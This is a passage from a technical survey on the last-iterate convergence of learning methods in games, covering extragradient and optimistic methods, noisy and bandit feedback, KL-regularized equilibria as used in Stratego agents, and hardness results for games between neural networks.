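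The players can't compute $w_{t+1}$ directly because the update depends on the gradient at $w_{t+1}$. Each step amounts to solving a smaller game in which both players pay a quadratic penalty for leaving their current parameters, which may take too much computation for neural networks. Extragradient replaces the unknown gradient with the one at the trial point, while the optimistic method extrapolates from the last two gradients. Both approximations are close when steps are small. In the $xy$ game, the exact factor is $1/(1+\eta^2)=1-\eta^2+\eta^4-\dots$, and extragradient reproduces the first three terms.

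Mokhtari and colleagues used this connection to prove geometric convergence, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Their proofs cover games of the form $x^\top By$ with an invertible matrix $B$, and games with enough curvature in each player's own parameters.

*Extragradient Method* (Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel, 2021) shows a limit to the resemblance between extragradient and the proximal-point method. In monotone games, the class to which most convergence proofs apply, two proximal-point runs from different starting points never move farther apart. But for each of the usual extragradient step sizes, there is a monotone game in which two extragradient runs move farther apart. The simplest proof for the proximal-point method therefore does not carry over to extragradient.

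### What monotonicity requires, and the rate it gives

A game is monotone if, for every pair of points $w$ and $w'$,

$$\langle \xi(w)-\xi(w'),\ w-w'\rangle\ge 0$$

In terms of the earlier split of the Jacobian, monotonicity means that the symmetric part never has a negative eigenvalue. Every convex-concave zero-sum game is monotone. The $xy$ game only just qualifies, because the left-hand side of the inequality is always zero. If both players minimize $xy$, each player's loss is still convex in its own parameter, but the game is not monotone. The proofs also need smoothness, meaning that the gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

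A convergence rate was proved for averaged iterates before one was proved for the last iterate. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) showed that the average's error is proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps of either method, by treating the steps as close approximations of proximal-point steps. Popov had already proved in 1980 that the last iterate converges in smooth convex-concave games, but he gave no rate.

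The rate for the last iterate turned out to be $1/\sqrt T$. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved it for extragradient under an extra assumption about second derivatives. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, proved it for the optimistic method, under the same assumption and for any number of players. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel then removed the assumption for extragradient. Slides by Gorbunov, Taylor and colleagues (2024), titled *Last-Iterate Convergence of Extragradient-Based Methods*, give the result with explicit constants. For $\eta=1/(\sqrt2L)$ it becomes

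$$\|\xi(w_T)\|\le\frac{2L\,\|w_0-w^*\|}{\sqrt{T+1}}$$

The norm of the gradient also never increases from one step to the next. The researchers found the proof with the help of a computer, which searched numerically for the game in which a single extragradient step does the most harm. The solution indicated which inequalities to combine.

These results assumed that parameters can take any value, which excludes probabilities. In *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Learning in Multi-Player Games*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) proved the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for both methods when each player's strategy must stay inside a convex set, again without the assumption about second derivatives. The usual measures of progress can rise temporarily in such games, so the proof uses the *tangent residual*, the size of the gradient after removing the part blocked by the set's boundary. This quantity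 never increases under extragradient.

The bounds for unlimited parameters use the gradient norm because exploitability would be uninformative. In the $xy$ game, for example, it is infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium. The two measures are closely related when deviations are limited. In games where the objective is linear in each player's parameters, the gradient norm equals the duality gap if players may deviate only to points within distance 1 of the equilibrium, as Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*.

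### How a slow worst case fits with geometric contraction

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues also proved that extragradient with a fixed step size cannot converge faster than $1/\sqrt T$ in the worst case, even in games of the form $x^\top Ay$ plus linear terms. This seems to contradict the worked example, where the distance shrinks by a constant factor per step.

The explanation is how strongly the players affect each other, which $a$ measures in the game $f=a\,xy$. The gradient norm is $a$ times the distance from equilibrium, and each extragradient step multiplies that distance by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2a^2+\eta^4a^4}$. This factor is below 1 whenever $0<a<1/\eta$, but very close to 1 when $a$ is small. The table shows the outcome after 10,000 steps with $\eta=0.1$, starting at distance 1.

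| Coupling $a$ | Remaining distance | Remaining gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about $2\times10^{-22}$ | about $2\times10^{-22}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

After $T$ steps, the gradient is small under strong coupling because the players are already very close to the equilibrium. It is also small under very weak coupling, where the players have hardly moved, because it was small from the start. The gradient norm is largest in between, at $a\approx1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, where about 0.61 of the initial distance remains and the norm is about $0.61/(\eta\sqrt T)$. For $T=100$ and $\eta=0.1$, this gives $a=1$, the original worked example. Each game in the family converges geometrically, but the game that is worst after $T$ steps changes with $T$, and the gradient norm in that game falls only as $1/\sqrt T$.

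A game $x^\top Ay$ has one coupling for each singular value of $A$, so it can have both strong and weak couplings. When it does, some combinations of parameters settle quickly while others keep drifting for most of a training run.

### Reaching a rate of 1/T

Anchoring can speed up the weakly coupled directions by adding a pull toward the starting point $w_0$ that fades with time. If the pull has strength $\lambda$, the parameters can rest only where it balances the gradient, so that $\xi(w)=\lambda(w_0-w)$. At such a point, the gradient norm is $\lambda$ times the distance from the start, however weak the coupling. If $\lambda$ fades like $1/t$, the gradient norm can shrink at the same rate. Yoon and Ryu used this idea to develop the extra anchored gradient method in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021), and proved that its last iterate after $T$ steps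 has a gradient norm proportional to $1/T$. They also proved that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Wu and colleagues asked whether better step sizes could achieve the same speed without an anchor. For a game with coupling $a$, the best extragradient step is about $0.71/a$, so weakly coupled games need large steps. In a strongly coupled game, the same steps move the players away from the equilibrium. With $a=1$, a single step of size 3 multiplies their distance from it by about 8.5, and undoing that takes about 15 steps of the best size. Their method takes mostly small steps and occasional large ones, with frequencies that follow a power law.

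If the trial and real steps are the same size, this schedule achieves a rate of $T^{-2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, and Wu and colleagues proved that no schedule with equal trial and real steps does substantially better. If the trial step is much larger than the real one, the rate improves to $T^{-1+\varepsilon}$, which is almost as good as with anchoring. The schedule is fixed in advance and does not depend on how long training will last.

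Their proof covers only unconstrained games whose objective is linear in each player's parameters. Such a game has the same structure at every scale, so a run that jumps 8.5 times further out loses only the time it takes to return. A neural network lacks this property, so a large jump could take it to a region with quite different gradients. Whether power-law steps speed up convergence in all convex-concave games remains open.

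### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, which drifts toward the border in matching pennies, also has an optimistic version. It multiplies the weight on each move by $e^{\eta(2p_t-p_{t-1})}$, where $p_t$ is the move's latest payoff and $p_{t-1}$ the one before. Earlier proofs that its last iterate converges applied to zero-sum matrix games with a single equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence for every smooth convex-concave objective over two sets of probabilities, with any fixed step size below $1/(3L)$. The proof allows several equilibria and any starting point that gives every move positive probability.

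When the optimistic gradient method slows down, it is approaching an equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights can also slow down near the border, where some probabilities are close to zero, because each update changes a probability only in proportion to its current size. The difficult part of Orabona's proof was showing that training cannot come to rest at a point where a player should be using a move it has almost abandoned. ChatGPT helped to find that argument.

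Orabona's theorem gives no rate, and no rate that depends only on the number of moves is possible. Cai, Kroer and colleagues proved this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024), using a game with two moves per player. Ann has a safe move and a risky one, and Ben gains whatever Ann loses. Ann's losses are as follows, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

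| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays safe | $1/2+\delta$ | $1/2$ |
| Ann plays risky | $0$ | $1$ |

When $\delta=0.01$, Ann plays safe about 99% of the time at equilibrium, and Ben plays 1 about 49.5% of the time. Suppose both start at even odds. Ben soon shifts to 2, which punishes the risky move, and Ann responds by playing safe almost always. Ben then earns at most $\delta$ more per round by playing 1, so he needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$ to return toward the equilibrium. Safe is the better move for Ann in all those rounds, and her algorithm adds each round's advantage to a running total.

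Once Ben plays 1 more than 49.5% of the time, Ann's risky move becomes better. But her total still favors safe by a wide margin, so she keeps playing it while Ben moves far past the equilibrium. The players then repeat the loop with gradually smaller swings. Cai, Kroer and colleagues proved that for every sufficiently small $\delta$, the duality gap can still be above a fixed constant after $1/\delta$ rounds. In their simulation with $\delta=0.01$, Ann's probability of playing safe came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and they needed 1,000 digits of precision to follow it.

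The optimistic gradient method converges quickly in the same game. When Ann reaches 100% safe, the projection onto valid probabilities discards any further advantage, so she can react soon after the risky move becomes better. The delay with exponential weights comes from keeping a total of all past payoffs. Optimistic "follow the regularized leader" rules with several other penalties, including squared distance, also keep this total and have the same problem.

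Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, explained the delay with an energy that measures the KL divergence from equilibrium. In matching pennies, this energy is the function $K(u,v)$ of the players' log-odds. Plain multiplicative weights raises it at every step, while the optimistic correction lowers it by an amount that depends on the energy's curvature. The curvature of $K$ for a player who plays heads with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.0025 at log-odds of 6, so the correction has little effect near the border.

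For games with one equilibrium that uses every move, they proved that the KL divergence shrinks geometrically, but the number of steps can grow exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. A matching lower bound shows that a better analysis cannot remove this dependence.

Their results also show that the choice of checkpoint and the measure of success both matter. In games with two moves per player, at least one of the first $T$ iterates has a duality gap of roughly $1/\sqrt T$, even though the last one may be far worse. No such guarantee holds for KL divergence, since the strategies in all of the first $T$ iterates can be far from the equilibrium's, even though in at least one iterate neither player could gain much by switching.

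A different change to multiplicative weights may avoid the problem. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) studied an extragradient version with a very large trial step and a small real one in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*. The trial step takes each player nearly to a best response to the opponent's current strategy. They proved that the duality gap shrinks geometrically in zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the game. In their experiments, the method performed as well as the optimistic gradient method and sometimes better, and the influence of old payoffs appeared to fade quickly.

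### Convergence without monotonicity

Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for these methods to converge. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves geometric convergence in harmonic games, which can have many players and need not be monotone. A game is *harmonic* if, whatever moves the players have chosen, the gains and losses from all possible changes by one player at a time sum to zero after each change is given a fixed positive weight. Matching pennies is an example because, in any outcome, the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2.

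In a harmonic game, the suitably weighted gradient is always perpendicular to the line from the current strategies to a certain equilibrium. The players therefore rotate around that equilibrium without moving closer, as in the $xy$ game, and optimism adds the missing inward pull. The theorem covers optimistic and extragradient versions of "follow the regularized leader" with several penalties, under a mild condition on the game. If there is more than one equilibrium, the theorem also determines which one the players reach from a given start. In harmonic games where players interact only in pairs, the plain versions move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

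This extends the guarantees to more games with conflicting interests, but the cancellation must hold exactly for every combination of moves. There is no reason to expect this in a game between two networks whose losses are nonlinear in their weights.

### Which assumptions neural networks break

All of these theorems assume exact gradients, which network training does not have. With noisy gradients, extragradient can fail even in the $xy$ game.

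The theorems also assume that every player uses the method, which is easy to arrange when one developer trains both models. An extragradient player needs the gradient at a point where the opponent has also taken its trial step, and against an uncooperative opponent the player's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. The optimistic gradient method keeps regret to about $\sqrt T$ against any opponent if its steps shrink over time and the losses are convex.

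Of the assumptions in these proofs, monotonicity is the one neural networks violate most seriously. GAN objectives are not convex-concave, and Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues note that few if any guarantees are known in that case, even for the average iterate. Researchers have also tried extragradient on language models trained on pairwise preferences. That game is monotone when each model is described by the probability it assigns to every possible response. But training changes the model's weights, and the probabilities depend on the weights nonlinearly, so the game need not be monotone in the weights.

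Without monotonicity, the correction that stops these methods from circling an equilibrium can also make them converge to a point that is not one. In the earlier example $f=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$, small gradient steps converge to $(0,0)$, which is not an equilibrium. Plain simultaneous steps of size 0.2 are too large to converge and spiral away from $(0,0)$, with the distance growing by about 4% per step in the long run. Extragradient steps of the same size converge to $(0,0)$, with the distance shrinking by about 24% per step.

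## Proofs with noisy rewards and regularized policies

In reinforcement learning, a model estimates its gradient from a sample of moves or responses and the rewards they receive, so the gradient is inexact. For example, a player with a true win rate of 50% will often win a few more or fewer than 50 games out of 100. Smaller steps average out such errors when one model minimizes one loss, but not in the $xy$ game, even with extragradient.

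### Extragradient with noise

Suppose both players use extragradient on $f=xy$, and every gradient that player $x$ measures contains an independent random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, showed that the expected squared distance from equilibrium, $D_t$, then follows

$$D_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)\,D_t+\eta^2(1+\eta^2)\,\sigma^2$$

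The first term is the contraction from the noise-free case, and the second is the noise that each step adds. For small steps, the contraction and the added noise are both proportional to $\eta^2$, so a smaller step reduces both by the same factor. With $\eta=0.1$, $D_t$ settles at $1.02\,\sigma^2$, and with $\eta=0.01$ it settles at $1.0002\,\sigma^2$. If $D_t$ starts at $\sigma^2$ or more, it never falls below $\sigma^2$ under any schedule of step sizes, including one that shrinks the steps during training.

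By comparison, when a single player minimizes $\tfrac12x^2$ under the same noise, each step pulls $x$ toward the minimum in proportion to $\eta$ and adds noise with variance proportional to $\eta^2$. The mean squared distance from the minimum settles at about $0.05\,\sigma^2$ with $\eta=0.1$ and $0.005\,\sigma^2$ with $\eta=0.01$.

Hsieh and colleagues repaired extragradient by making the trial step larger than the real one. With a trial step of size $\gamma$ and a real step of size $\eta$, the recursion becomes

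$$D_{t+1}=\left((1-\gamma\eta)^2+\eta^2\right)D_t+\eta^2(1+\gamma^2)\,\sigma^2$$

When $\gamma$ is much larger than $\eta$, the pull is about $2\gamma\eta$ while the noise is still proportional to $\eta^2$, so smaller real steps now bring the players closer to equilibrium.

| Trial step $\gamma$ | Real step $\eta$ | Squared distance where training settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $1.02\,\sigma^2$ |
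| 0.01 | 0.01 | $1.0002\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $0.067\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | $0.0063\,\sigma^2$ |

The squared distance falls like $1/t$ in every monotone game with linear gradients if the trial step stays fixed and the real step shrinks like $1/t$. Hsieh and colleagues proved convergence with probability one for smooth monotone games in general when both steps shrink and the real step shrinks faster.

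### Reducing the noise or adding a pull

Another repair is to make the gradient estimates more accurate. Averaging over a batch of samples divides $\sigma^2$ by the batch size, so the players settle closer to equilibrium, but they converge only if the batches keep growing. Variance reduction takes less computation. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it by evaluating the same random sample at the old and the new parameters. If the parameters have barely moved, the sampling errors in the two evaluations nearly cancel. Reusing a sample this way is easy with a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the old and new policies draw different samples, so the developer has to reweight them.

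Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, left the noise alone and added a small quadratic penalty to the objective:

$$f_\tau(x,y)=f(x,y)+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|x\|^2-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|y\|^2$$

The penalty adds an inward pull proportional to $\tau\eta$, which outweighs the noise when $\eta$ is small. The penalty also moves the equilibrium. The game $f=(x-1)(y-1)$ has its equilibrium at $(1,1)$, but with $\tau=0.1$ the players converge toward about $(1.09,\ 0.89)$.

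With a larger $\tau$, the method converges faster but to a worse point. For a run of known length $T$, Zheng and colleagues set $\tau=T^{-1/4}$ and proved that the duality gap of the last iterate shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ for both extragradient and the optimistic method. The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about $T^{-1/7}$. Their methods are "single-loop", meaning that they don't involve solving a smaller problem between updates, and they don't need growing batches. If the length of the run is unknown, $\tau$ has to shrink during the run, and the proven rate for constrained games drops to $t^{-1/5}$.

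Two months later, Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ without knowing the length of the run in advance. Their method is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, with no trial step, plus a pull toward the starting point that fades like $t^{-1/4}$ relative to the gradient. With variance reduction and two gradient evaluations per step, they reached $t^{-1/2}$.

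### Players who see only their own payoffs

The noisy gradients so far still covered every parameter, but a player in a matrix game may see only the loss from the one move it samples. The usual estimate divides this loss by the probability of the chosen move and assigns zero to all other moves. It is correct on average but very noisy for rare moves. If a move always has a loss of 1 and the player chooses it 1% of the time, the estimate for that move is 100 in 1% of rounds and 0 in the rest.

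Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved a limit on how fast the last iterate can converge under these conditions. Their players are uncoupled, so they neither communicate nor see each other's moves. The proof uses a game in which Ann loses with the following probabilities, and Ben wins whenever she loses.

| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
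| Ann plays 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is either $0.05$ or $-0.05$, and Ann does not know which. She should play 1 about 59% of the time in one case and 43% in the other. Ben's equilibrium strategy is an even mix in both cases. Against it, Ann loses half the time whatever she does, so she cannot learn the value of $\varepsilon$ from her payoffs.

Ann can learn only while Ben is away from equilibrium. If he plays 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$, the probability that her first move loses differs by $4\delta\,|\varepsilon|$ between the two cases. If Ben always played 1, the difference would be 10 percentage points, which Ann could detect in about 100 rounds (taking two standard errors as the threshold). But Ben's strategy must converge too. With $\delta=0.05$, the difference is only 1 percentage point and takes about 10,000 rounds to detect. Halving the players' exploitability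 means halving both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, which reduces the difference to a quarter of a point and increases the number of rounds Ann needs to about 160,000.

In general, no uncoupled algorithm can guarantee a root-mean-square exploitability that falls faster than $t^{-1/4}$. The limit for mean exploitability is slightly weaker, at $t^{-1/3}$. At the $t^{-1/4}$ rate, a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For the average strategies, the rate is $t^{-1/2}$, so the same reduction takes 100 times as many.

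Algorithms approached this limit in steps. The best high-probability rate was $t^{-1/8}$ in 2023. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) improved it to about $t^{-1/5}$ with a general method for turning the average strategies of one learning rule into the current strategies of another. Fiegel and colleagues reached $t^{-1/4}$, but their algorithms either needed both players to share a random seed or gave the full guarantee only near a preset final round.

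*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. With high probability, the exploitability of its algorithm stays below a constant times $t^{-1/4}\log t$ at every round. The log-barrier is the function $-\sum_i\log p_i$ of a player's move probabilities, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The algorithm uses it both as a penalty that shrinks over time and to measure the size of each step. Suppose a move with probability 0.01 has just incurred a loss of 1, and $\eta=0.1$. Multiplicative weights would multiply the move's weight by $e^{-10}$, practically eliminating it after a single bad result. A log-barrier step divides its probability by roughly 1.1, however rare the move is. The proof does not give the constants in the bound, which may be very large.

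A developer who trains both models can record both players' moves. Ann would then know which column each payoff came from and could estimate every entry of the table, even if her opponent played each column equally often. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that the last iterate can then converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Their algorithm estimates the whole payoff matrix and occasionally solves a regularized version of it. That works for a modest number of moves, but two language models could play for years without repeating a pair of long responses.

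### Regularized equilibria and magnetic mirror descent

In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty applies to the policy's probabilities. Each player maximizes its payoff minus $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, where $\pi$ is its policy and $\rho$ is a reference policy. If $\rho$ is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. Researchers use the same penalty when they train language models on pairwise preferences.

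The penalty makes a zero-sum matrix game *strongly monotone*, meaning that for some $\mu>0$

$$\langle \xi(w)-\xi(w'),\ w-w'\rangle\ge\mu\,\|w-w'\|^2$$

Ordinary monotonicity requires only that the left-hand side is not negative. A strongly monotone game has a single equilibrium, and the gradients move the players toward it from any starting point. With a uniform reference policy, this equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*, where each player chooses moves with probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\alpha}$, so better moves are more likely but no move has probability zero.

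Magnetic mirror descent is a simple method for finding such equilibria. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. If $q_t$ is the vector of expected payoffs of a player's moves, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \langle q_t,\pi\rangle-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

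which has the solution

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\left[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

The "magnet" is the reference $\rho$, and the last penalty keeps each step small. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives multiplicative weights. In matching pennies with a uniform magnet, the matcher's log-odds of playing heads become

$$u_{t+1}=\frac{u_t+2\eta\tanh(v_t/2)}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

The only change from multiplicative weights is the division by $1+\alpha\eta$. With $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per round near the even mix, whereas without the penalty it grows by 1%. The division also halves the influence of old payoffs about every 70 rounds, so the running totals that slow down optimistic multiplicative weights cannot grow without limit.

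Sokota and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\alpha\eta$ per step if $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$. The largest step size allowed is proportional to $\alpha$, so the number of steps needed for a given reduction grows like $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. In matching pennies, where $L=1$, a tenfold reduction takes at most 59 steps with $\alpha=0.2$ and about 5,800 with $\alpha=0.02$.

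A small $\alpha$ is still attractive because it leaves less bias. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which both players' reference policies choose heads 99.9% of the time. With a penalty of 0.2, the matcher plays heads about 90% of the time at the regularized equilibrium, and the other player does so 26% of the time. In the original game, this pair of strategies has an exploitability of 1.27 out of a possible 2. A penalty of 0.02 would reduce that to about 0.14.

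The theorem for magnetic mirror descent assumes exact payoffs. Fiegel and colleagues analyzed a similar KL-regularized method for players who see only their own payoffs. After $T$ rounds, its distance from the regularized equilibrium is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$, while the bias from regularization is at most proportional to $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to about $T^{-1/4}$ balances the two and again gives an exploitability of order $T^{-1/4}$.

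### Moving the reference policy

One can keep $\alpha$ fixed and move the reference instead of weakening the penalty. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proposed in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* to solve the regularized game, use its equilibrium as the next reference, and repeat. The following results continue the matching-pennies example with a penalty of 0.2.

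| Stage | Matcher plays heads | Other player plays heads | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.05 |

If $\pi_k$ is the pair of policies after stage $k$ and $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the original game, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1})$$

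with each divergence added over the two players. Every stage that changes the policies therefore brings them closer to equilibrium, and Perolat and colleagues used this to prove convergence to an equilibrium of the original game. Each stage is in effect a proximal-point step that measures distance by KL divergence. The penalty vanishes at the end because the reference and the policy coincide.

Like most proofs for extragradient, that argument needs monotonicity. The earlier example $f=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$ shows what can go wrong without it. A quadratic penalty with $\tau=2$ turns $f$ into $\tfrac12x^2+3xy-2y^2$, which has an equilibrium at $(0,0)$. Moving the reference in stages leads to this point, and the distance to it shrinks by about 45% per stage in the long run. But in the original game, player $x$ could still gain by leaving $(0,0)$.

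DeepNash, a DeepMind system, applied the staged method to Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Perolat and colleagues subtracted the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference from a player's reward and added it to the opponent's, which kept the game zero-sum. A neural network then trained by self-play for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting policy became the next reference. The proof assumes each stage reaches its equilibrium exactly, but DeepNash approximated it from sampled games. The network also gave every bad move a small positive probability, so the researchers added a step that removed very unlikely moves.

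DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. These results show that it played well, but they don't measure how close it was to equilibrium. Measuring exploitability requires a best response, which Perolat and colleagues considered intractable to compute in Stratego.

Its successor, Ataraxos, weakens the penalty during training and shrinks its policy updates along with it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat the most decorated Stratego player in history with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They attribute the stable training to keeping the updates in proportion to the penalty, much as the theorem for magnetic mirror descent requires. However, *NashDreamer* (2026), which compares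 methods for games with hidden information, notes that magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence results when the penalty shrinks or the magnet changes.

Simpler training can also produce strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters, although the theorems about average strategies do not cover averaged parameters.

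## Hardness proofs for games between neural networks

Suppose players $x$ and $y$ each pick a number between 0 and 1. Player $x$ tries to match $y$'s number, minimizing $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$, while $y$ tries to be as far from $x$ as possible, maximizing it. This objective is convex in both $x$ and $y$, but the proofs for convex-concave games need it to be concave in $y$. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give this game as an example with no solution. If the numbers differ, $x$ can gain by matching, and if they are equal, $y$ can gain by moving away.

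The order of moves now matters. If $x$ commits first, its best choice is 1/2, and $y$ then earns 1/4 by going to either end. If $y$ commits first, $x$ matches it and $y$ earns nothing:

$$\min_x\max_y (x-y)^2=\tfrac14,\qquad \max_y\min_x (x-y)^2=0$$

In a convex-concave game on bounded sets, these two values are equal. Mixed strategies restore an equilibrium here, with $y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1 and $x$ fixed at 1/2. But a network in training has only one set of parameters at a time.

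Under simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, both players move in the same direction at the same speed, so the gap between them stays constant until $y$ reaches the border, after which $x$ catches up. From $(0.3,\ 0.4)$, training ends at $(1,1)$, where both gradients are zero. This pair is as exploitable as any in the game, because $y could get the highest possible payoff, 1, by jumping to 0.

### GANs without an equilibrium

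*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) showed that several standard GAN objectives can have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs $wz+u$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and $w$ must lie between −1 and 1. The discriminator can be any function $D$ whose slope stays between −1 and 1. It maximizes the average of $D$ on real data minus the average of $D$ on generated data, the Wasserstein GAN objective.

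The generator's closest match to the data is $w=1$, $u=0$. Its output is still too narrow, so the best discriminator gives higher scores to points farther from zero, with $D(x)=|x|$. Against that discriminator, the generator does better by moving all its output away from zero. Setting $u=10$ lowers the objective from 0.8 to about −8.4. The discriminator would then change its scores, so this match is not stable. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium.

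The result depends on whether the generator's distribution is wider or narrower than the data's. If the data have a standard deviation below 1 and $w$ must be at least 1, the best discriminator gives higher scores to points near zero. The generator then cannot lower its loss by changing $w$, so an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can reproduce the data exactly, as Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. In practical GANs, regularization usually prevents the generator from reproducing the training data exactly. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminators of trained image GANs, the generators could still lower their loss.

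### Three kinds of local solution

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore look for points that satisfy weaker, local conditions.

The weakest condition is first-order stationarity. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an *$\varepsilon$-approximate first-order stationary point* if, for all allowed $x$ and $y$,

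$$\langle\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*),\,x-x^*\rangle\ge-\varepsilon,\qquad \langle\nabla_y f(x^*,y^*),\,y-y^*\rangle\le\varepsilon$$

At an exact stationary point in the interior of the allowed set, both gradients are zero. On the boundary, a point can also be stationary if a gradient step points out of the set. A local Nash equilibrium meets a stricter condition, which is that neither player can gain from any small change made alone. In the matching game, every point with $x=y$ is stationary, but none is a local Nash equilibrium, because $y$ gains $\delta^2$ by moving a distance $\delta$.

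Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that both conditions overlook the order of play. A GAN designer wants a generator that does well against the best discriminator for it, so the generator is in effect the leader. They define a *local minimax point* as a pair for which, for all small enough $\delta$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

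$$f(x^*,y)\le f(x^*,y^*)\le\max_{|y'-y^*|\le h(\delta)}f(x,y')$$

for some function $h(\delta)$ that goes to zero with $\delta$. Player $y$ is at a local maximum, and $x$ cannot gain by moving once $y$ has made a small adjustment in response. This is a local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

The earlier example $f=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$ shows that a local minimax point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. Its stationary point $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium. But $y$'s best response to $x$ is $1.5x$, which makes the objective $1.75x^2$. This is minimized at $x=0$, so the point is local minimax. Gradient descent-ascent converges there, which is a failure if the designer wanted a Nash equilibrium but not if the goal was a good leader.

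Local minimax points may not exist either, and the leader's best choice need not even be stationary. Jin and colleagues give the example $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ as the leader. When $x$ is 0, $y$ can respond with $\pi$ or $-\pi$. Moving $x$ in either direction would make one of those responses better for $y$, so the leader should choose 0. At $(0,\pi)$, however, the gradient for $x$ is $0.2\pi$, so gradient training leaves the point immediately.

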